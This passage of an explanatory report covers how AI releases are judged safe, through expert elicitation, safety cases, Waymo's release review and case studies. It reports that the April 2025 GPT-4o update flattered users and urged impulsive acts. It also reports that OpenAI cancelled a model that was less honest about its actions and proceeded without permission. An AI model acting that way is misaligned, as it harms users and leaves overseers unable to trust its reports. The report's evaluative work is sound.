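Roger Cooke's 1991 "classical model" instead weights experts by their performance on questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the answer lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer below the range, one above it, and nine on each side of the median within it. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least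 as badly by chance. The analysts multiply this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. They give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, so an expert whose narrow ranges usually miss the answer has almost no influence.

The city could take its known questions from earlier chatbots whose failure rates it had measured. Few organisations have such records. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to two further obstacles, the cost of elicitation and the shortage of experts who understand both AI development and the area where harm might occur.

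### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Experts can also help link a test score to the harm that follows, which likelihood ratios don't do. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried this for cyberattacks. In Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts made estimates for one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already gained access create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of this step succeeding without AI at 25%.

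The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read the material, estimate, discuss and revise.

The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The wide range came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard technical puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the puzzles were too self-contained to be good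 evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

Each group discussed the tasks separately, which didn't reliably bring the groups' average estimates closer together. The gap between the averages narrowed slightly on the second and third tasks but grew from 18 to 25 percentage points on the fourth, where one expert moved from 40% to 55%, toward colleagues at 60%. Experts who have persuaded each other are no longer independent sources, so a larger panel may add less information than its size suggests.

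SaferAI then extended the approach to complete attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which aims at statements such as a given percentage chance of more than a given amount of damage in a year. The risk is a product of four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

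The analysts first estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. Experts then say how each factor would change at different benchmark scores, giving a most likely value and a range. A program repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to nine kinds of attack, each represented as a Bayesian network. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack, and language models playing experts gave estimates on a larger scale. The AI models of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

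The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. These differences grow when analysts multiply the estimates together. A five-step attack succeeds 8% of the time if each step has a 60% chance of success, and 17% if each has a 70% chance. None of the selected benchmarks measured social engineering, the manipulation of people, so they also fit some steps poorly. For these reasons, the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

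The city could build a much simpler model. If 10,000 claimants a month asked about deadlines and the assistant misled 0.5% of them, 50 would receive wrong advice. If half of those acted on it and a fifth of that group missed a deadline as a result, five people a month would lose a payment. The benchmark provides evidence only about the 0.5% rate. Staff who handle late claims could better estimate the other two rates.

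### Simulated experts

Language models could make these studies much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz had five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds estimate how well AI agents scored on three hacking benchmarks, then checked the estimates against the actual scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were relying on real information about those agents and benchmarks.

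Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average across the five tasks. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more pessimistic human group by only 5 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. A simulated panel can therefore resemble a human one, but we can't tell whether either is right because nobody knows the true probability that the criminals would succeed.

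The simulated experts were also less independent than they looked. In a repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study, experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Experts with the same background but different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Close agreement among five personas is therefore weak evidence that their estimate is accurate. In the benchmark test, the personas' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Comparing first-round answers from several models could give a better idea of the uncertainty.

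### Dempster-Shafer combination

An expert may have some reason to think a system is unsafe but no basis for dividing the remaining probability between "safe" and "unsafe". Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the expert assign part of their belief to "either", as long as the total is still 1.

Suppose one source of evidence on the assistant assigns 0.6 to "acceptable" and 0.4 to "either", while another assigns 0.8 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "either". Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of assignments and gives the product to whatever the two have in common:

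- "unsafe" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32;
- "acceptable" gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12;
- "either" gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The remaining 0.48 belongs to the contradictory pair, "acceptable" and "unsafe". The rule discards it and divides the other values by 0.52 so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.62 to "unsafe", 0.23 to "acceptable" and 0.15 to "either". The support for "unsafe" is therefore between 62% and 77%, depending on how much of the 0.15 for "either" belongs to it.

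Discarding the contradiction can lead to absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and 1% sure of a brain tumour, while another is 99% sure of concussion and 1% sure of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales the remainder to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

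The extreme result occurs because each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. Ordinary probability has the same problem, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever evidence follows. If each doctor moved one percentage point from their favoured diagnosis to "any of these", the rule would give meningitis and concussion 49% each and a tumour 1.5%. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule should therefore leave some belief undecided and report how much belief the rule discarded. The rule also requires independent sources, so it wouldn't solve the city's problem with repeated prompts.

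### Which guesses matter

The main objection to all these methods is that their inputs are guesses. Nobody measured the city's prior odds, its red teams' success rates or the link between the two languages, and multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks more reliable than any of them. Bloomfield and Littlewood acknowledge the "huge difficulty" of assigning values even in their simple formulas.

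A committee that releases the English service without putting numbers on its guesses has still judged that the risk is low enough, and its members may have relied on very different assumptions. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, argue that assessing risk properly requires a figure for confidence in the claim. Once the guesses are written as numbers, officials can do a sensitivity analysis, changing the numbers one at a time to see whether the decision changes.

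| Change to one assumption | English odds | Second-language odds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.029 | 8 |
| Prior odds of 2 instead of 1 | 0.058 | 16 |
| Harm rates of 0.5% and 0.25% instead of 1% and 0.5% | 0.108 | 8 |
| Campaigns find the failure in 20% of unsafe assistants, not 40% | 0.052 | 4 |
| Campaigns find it in 10% of acceptable assistants, not 5% | 0.032 | 4 |
| English campaigns only repeated the benchmark | 0.073 | 8 |
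| 80% chance that both languages have the same status | 0.080 | 2.2 |
| 1% chance that the benchmark's grader misses everything | 0.074 | 8 |

With the limit at 0.05, the second-language service fails in every row, so officials can hold it back without settling any of the other disagreements. They could have released it only if, before the tests, they had put the odds that it was unsafe at 1 to 160 or lower.

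The decision to release in English is much less robust, because six of the seven changes reverse it. It would also reverse if the city considered an unsafe release more than about 34 times as bad as a needless delay. An official who reported only the original odds of 0.029 would give the council a false sense of safety.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter and can't reveal an assumption that nobody listed, but it does help officials decide what to check next. For example, the English release fails if the chance of a completely broken grader is above about 0.4%. Staff can easily check for this by slipping a few answers with wrong deadlines into the benchmark results. If the grader flags even one of them, it doesn't miss everything.

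## Structured safety arguments and Waymo's release review

Deliberately adding wrong answers to the benchmark would resolve one doubt about the city's grader. Officials will have other doubts that no single calculation can resolve, and they can record and answer each one in a safety case. Engineers wrote these structured arguments for nuclear plants and railways long before anyone wrote one for AI.

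The author starts with a top claim that names the system, its use and the acceptable level of risk. The author then divides it into sub-claims that should together be enough to make it true, and has to explain why they are. The author keeps dividing the sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a record or an expert's opinion to support it directly.

The author also records doubts that would break part of the argument if they proved justified, which safety engineers call defeaters. Some defeaters are counterexamples, which directly contradict a claim. Others concern the evidence, such as a grader that misses wrong answers, or the reasoning, such as using a sound English test to support a claim about another language. The author can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. Some doubts will remain, and the case should list them so that whoever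 approves the release knows what they are accepting.

### The benefits assistant as a safety case

The city's top claim could be that people who ask the assistant about benefits are no more likely to get advice that could cost them a payment than people who ask the city's staff. Suppose the city has now checked a sample of staff answers and found such advice in 1% of them. The argument might then look like this:

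| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Recorded doubt | What could answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The city knows who could lose a payment, and how | Impact assessment | Its authors may have missed a route to harm | Interviews with claimants and advice workers |
| 2. In English, at most 1% of answers contain such advice | 520 clean benchmark prompts, two clean campaigns | The grader may miss wrong answers | Known wrong answers added to the results |
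| 3. The same is true in the second language | None | The third campaign repeatedly produced wrong advice | A repair, then new tests in that language |
| 4. The tests describe the version the city will release | Audit | Staff may change the assistant's instructions after the audit | A freeze on changes, or a new check after each one |
| 5. Staff would correct wrong advice before a claimant lost a payment | None | The city deletes complaint logs after seven days | Longer storage and a trial of the complaints process |

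The benchmark supports claim 2 because its 95% bound of 0.57% is below the staff's 1%. The impact assessment supports claim 1. It also found that 4% of claimants write in the second language, which is why claims 2 and 3 are separate. The audit supports claim 4, but one of the auditor's findings raises doubt about claim 5.

The third red-team campaign is a counterexample to claim 3. In the earlier calculation, which pooled all the evidence, another 305 clean English prompts would have been enough to outweigh the failure. In the safety case, those prompts would strengthen claim 2, but claim 3 would still have a demonstrated failure against it and no evidence in its favour.

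To answer the doubt, the city could repair the fault and repeat the steps that caused it. A repair can work for those exact steps but fail on close variants, so the city would also need a new red-team campaign and a benchmark in the second language. By the rule of three, if about 300 independent prompts produced no failures, the city could be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than the staff's 1%.

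Officials could instead narrow the top claim to English and switch off the second language. That removes claim 3 but raises a new doubt, because some claimants might then use the English service and misunderstand it. Or they could show that the wrong advice does no harm, for instance because every claimant also gets a letter with the right deadline.

The failure also raises doubt about claim 2, because the same model answers in both languages. A careful author would record that doubt too and ask the assistant the same questions in English, which would take an afternoon.

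The structure doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. The 300 prompts came from the statistics, and the 1% limit came from a decision to use the staff's performance as the standard.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for the most advanced AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says a case should contain safety objectives, arguments, evidence and a description of the system it covers. An inability argument gets harder to make as models improve, so developers have to rely more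 on the other kinds. Some developers now publish arguments in this style, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

These proposals did not settle how confident a reader should be in a top claim, which usually states without qualification that the risk is acceptable. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using an argument that a model could not give meaningful help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, as earlier work on two-legged arguments would suggest, but trying to do so improved the argument. They also proposed a way to rank defeaters so that a developer investigates the most important ones first.

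Other researchers want a broader top claim. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for a case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. It should weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, combine the social and technical arguments, and follow the established norms of safety engineering. For the city, an English-only release could satisfy a narrow claim about wrong advice, and the safety case would never mention the claimants that the release shuts out. A wider claim is harder to prove, though, and people may disagree about what counts as fair.

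The rules a model operates under also need evidence. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three AI agents play a game in which they had to pool enough resources to reach a target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agents were eliminated. Chen changed only that rule, across 228 starting conditions and seven sets of models, for a total of 33,924 games. Depending on the set of models, the choice of rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the others.

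This is an artificial game, and its numbers are weak evidence about any real product. But it gives a good reason to distrust a safety case that a developer reuses from one model to the next. Chen proposes certifying rules only provisionally, for a stated context and set of models, and writing the residual risks and monitoring duties into the case.

### Authors who argue toward release

The people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who try to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She thinks analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

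The standard example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway. They missed dangers that the safety case should have revealed.

One response is to have the argument written by people who neither built the system nor ran the tests. This helps, but an author who works for the same organisation still knows what its managers hope to read. Recording doubts also helps, provided that the author doesn't control the list, since an author who does could include only doubts that are easy to answer. The list is more useful if red-teamers, auditors and front-line staff can add to it, and if the author needs someone else's agreement to mark a doubt as answered.

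Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", a written argument that the system is dangerous. The city could ask its third red team to write one, since that team already has a failure to start from and no stake in the launch date.

None of this has much of a track record in AI. Driverless cars are the best place to look for evidence on how a structured release process works over many releases.

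### What Waymo reviews

Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it approves releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria and the people who apply them. Everyone who wrote it works for Waymo, so it is the company's description of its own process. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts this review before any safety-relevant software update, expansion into a new area or introduction of a new vehicle.

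Waymo also has a safety case, but it is about the company's process. In it, Waymo argues that if it applies its methods consistently, the releases it approves will pose no unreasonable risk, which is the industry's usual definition of safety. In the release review, Waymo applies those methods to one release at a time. The same twelve criteria form the branches of the safety case and the agenda of the review.

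| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the work done to reduce them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how serious the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
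| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
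| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff close them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend the service |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives. Others, such as verification and risk management, measure whether staff have finished the safety work and done it properly. The second group resembles an audit, but the company conducts it itself.

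**Collision avoidance testing** compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. A scenario counts in the software's favour if the software does better than that driver, against it if it does worse, and as neutral if they do equally well. Reviewers consider whether a collision occurs and how badly it would injure someone. They grade scenarios in groups, and the minimum passing score varies by group. A good result can offset a bad one within a group but not across groups, so good results with cars can't make up for failure with pedestrians.

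To assess **predicted collision risk**, reviewers compare the new release's expected collision rate with an adjusted rate for human drivers. The estimate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would have happened if events had gone differently. Reviewers also ask how confident they can be in the difference between the two rates, whether the new release is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

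The simulations are necessary because serious crashes are rare. On its safety data page, Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the benchmark. Waymo can't do that before every update, so the prediction depends partly on how realistic the simulations are.

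For **rules of the road**, staff first identify the applicable traffic laws and turn them into testable requirements. The software then has to reach minimum scores on set groups of scenarios. For the behaviours that Waymo considers most important, reviewers also compare predicted violations per mile, or successes per encounter, with a target. They read through a selection of individual events too, since a rate doesn't show whether a violation was trivial or frightening.

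### How Waymo reaches a decision

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results. Favarò and colleagues describe a three-tier process. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and later reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets at the start and the release at the end. The owners help set the standards they report against, so the process depends heavily on how rigorously the committee and the board challenge the owners' targets and reports.

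Reviewers weigh measurements and qualitative findings together instead of adding up the twelve results, because Favarò and colleagues say that a complete numerical total of risks from such different sources isn't currently achievable. Some criteria may count for more than others, partly because they differ in maturity. A new method usually starts as background information and becomes a formal criterion only after it has proved useful.

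The criteria have no formal order of priority, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. But single events have blocked an entire deployment, and others have led Waymo to restrict cars already in service. A single event can therefore act almost as a veto, though Waymo has no written rule for when it does. This avoids the false alarms that come with many fixed gates, but outsiders can't tell in advance which events would be bad enough to trigger the veto.

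When it approves a release, the Safety Board also decides which conditions (such as dense fog) the cars may drive in, how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how to divide that mileage between cities. A mileage cap limits the total harm even if the rate of harm is uncertain. If a release caused one harmful event per million miles, the expected number of events would be two under a cap of two million miles and 20 under a cap of 20 million. During the rollout, staff compare the cars' behaviour with the predictions behind the approval.

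Waymo also addresses the worry that a safety case's authors may favour release. Certified safety experts who neither designed nor ran the methods led the writing of its safety case, to help uncover defeaters and limit confirmation bias. The owners of the methods then checked the text for accuracy, and another reviewer, independent of the authors but inside the company, looked for bias.

The published account leaves out the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they point to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some of its benchmarks. Without the numbers, readers can follow the process but cannot tell whether the standards are strict.

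### How well the predictions held

Waymo's criteria paper doesn't give the predictions for individual releases either, so outsiders have to judge those predictions by what happened afterwards. The crash record is good. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58.

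IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large difference, with 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The institute also thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. City figures in AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

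This is strong evidence that Waymo has kept collisions low on ordinary streets, but much weaker evidence about rare situations. Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways. The 2025 and 2026 recalls concern rare situations and freeway driving.

The first of them involved school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. Waymo explained what went wrong in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). An older feature made the cars move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past.

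This release had passed the review. Driving data from earlier releases couldn't have revealed the fault, because the behaviour began with this one. Field monitoring detected it. The first known event was on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and all the affected cars had a fix by 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board looked at the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

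In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and most of the incidents under review came after Waymo said the repair was complete. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The inquiry is meant to establish whether the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately investigating the Austin incidents.

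Freeway driving followed a similar course and ended in a recall, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the committee imposed new restrictions the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

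*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars kept entering closed lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that an incident had occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

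The resulting recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already corrected. Earlier in the year, the company had recalled cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

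Waymo's ability to withdraw a function quickly is a strength, and it may be one reason these faults led to so few injuries. The failed repairs are a more serious problem. In a safety case, the June software update would be the answer to a recorded doubt about construction zones. Waymo accepted that answer and put the cars back on the freeway, but the incidents in October and November showed that it was wrong, or at least incomplete. Reviewers should have demanded more evidence for this second fix, because the April measures had already failed.

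An investigation does not always mean that a prediction failed. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but a careful human driver might have hit the child too.

California's regulator weighed the evidence differently from Waymo. It treated construction zones as a separate hazard, so the low crash rate on surface streets couldn't offset the incursions. It also acted before anyone was hurt. To return to the state's freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the regulator, rather than Waymo, will decide whether that evidence is good enough.

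## When the findings contradict each other

Waymo's low crash rate and its incidents in construction zones point in opposite directions, but both can be true because they concern different hazards. Many apparent contradictions disappear in this way. Before weighing one finding against another, a decision-maker should ask:

- Do the findings concern the same hazard?
- Did the testers examine the same version, with the same instructions, filters and tools?
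- Do the findings cover the same users and conditions?
- Could each method have detected what the other found?

The city's clean English benchmark, for example, doesn't contradict the wrong advice in the second language.

When a red team and a benchmark disagree, staff can often find out why by swapping the test material. For instance, they could give the benchmark's grader the wrong answers the red team obtained, or send the red team's exact messages to the version the benchmark tested. If the failure doesn't recur in that version, the two versions may differ, or the first result may have been a fluke.

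The findings may also differ by chance. Suppose two teams each send the same 300 prompts to the same version, and one gets no failures while the other gets six. If the tests were identical, all six failures would fall to one team only about 3% of the time. A hidden difference is more likely, such as a setting that makes the answers more random. Reviewers need to weigh the findings against each other only if none of these checks explains the conflict.

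### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company held before the release:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
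| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No reported obstacle to launch |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. They released it because of the positive signals from users.

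The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

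The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the internal warning had been more specific. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. How specific the warning was matters because staff know what to test when a hazard is named, while a general feeling of unease is hard to follow up.

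### Why the good results counted for so little

The good results and the testers' unease concerned different hazards. A sycophantic model can be just as good at maths and coding, so the offline scores had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for sycophancy. The same goes for tests of malicious use, because sycophancy can harm people who have no malicious intent. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a developer like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and warns that so many measurements can make researchers discount what they haven't measured.

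The user trial was probably misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A sycophantic update may therefore be more likely than an acceptable one to do well in a user trial. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it.

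Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose managers start with a 10% chance that the update is harmfully sycophantic, or odds of 0.11. If testers feel uneasy about 90% of sycophantic updates and 40% of acceptable ones, their unease multiplies the odds by 2.25, to 0.25. If a sycophantic update wins the user trial 80% of the time and an acceptable one 60%, the win multiplies the odds by 1.33, to 0.33, or a 25% chance. If the managers consider releasing a sycophantic update five times as bad as withholding a good one, they should release only at odds of 0.2 or less, so they should hold this update back. If they had wrongly multiplied the odds by 0.2 for the user trial, they would have calculated odds of 0.05 and released it.

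The testers' warning was weak evidence too. Lambert notes that many models behave oddly and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, managers learn little from their unease. OpenAI could estimate how useful such warnings are by recording the testers' opinions before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

Withdrawing the update did not remove the hazard. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But that version was one of the last couple of updates, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They don't attribute these cases to the withdrawn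 update, which was available for only a few days, but the cases suggest that a loss ratio of five could be much too low.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or staff judgement would be enough, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

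Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also listed the question of who had authorised the April release as unanswered.

The promised sycophancy tests appeared in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the latest GPT-4o model a score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The figures from real use are better evidence, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, and a model trained to lower a score may do so without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI published no threshold for stopping the launch, so readers can't tell whether the test can block a release.

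In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

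The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

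This is a change, because in May 2025 OpenAI was still using its deception tests mainly to track progress. But a fall in measured scores could by itself explain the cancellation. The cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its harder promise to block a launch on staff judgement even when the scores look good.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model had a good result in testing but a bad one in live use. The model scored welfare applications and flagged those that investigators should examine. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people from getting into debt by having to repay benefits. But an investigation can itself be distressing, since officials may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

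Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

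The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the project to end. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

These opinions conflict less than they seem to. The council mainly objected that the city should not profile applicants in this way for so small a problem, and no test of accuracy or bias could settle that. An official could therefore accept every technical finding in the project's favour and still agree with the council.

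The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
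| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

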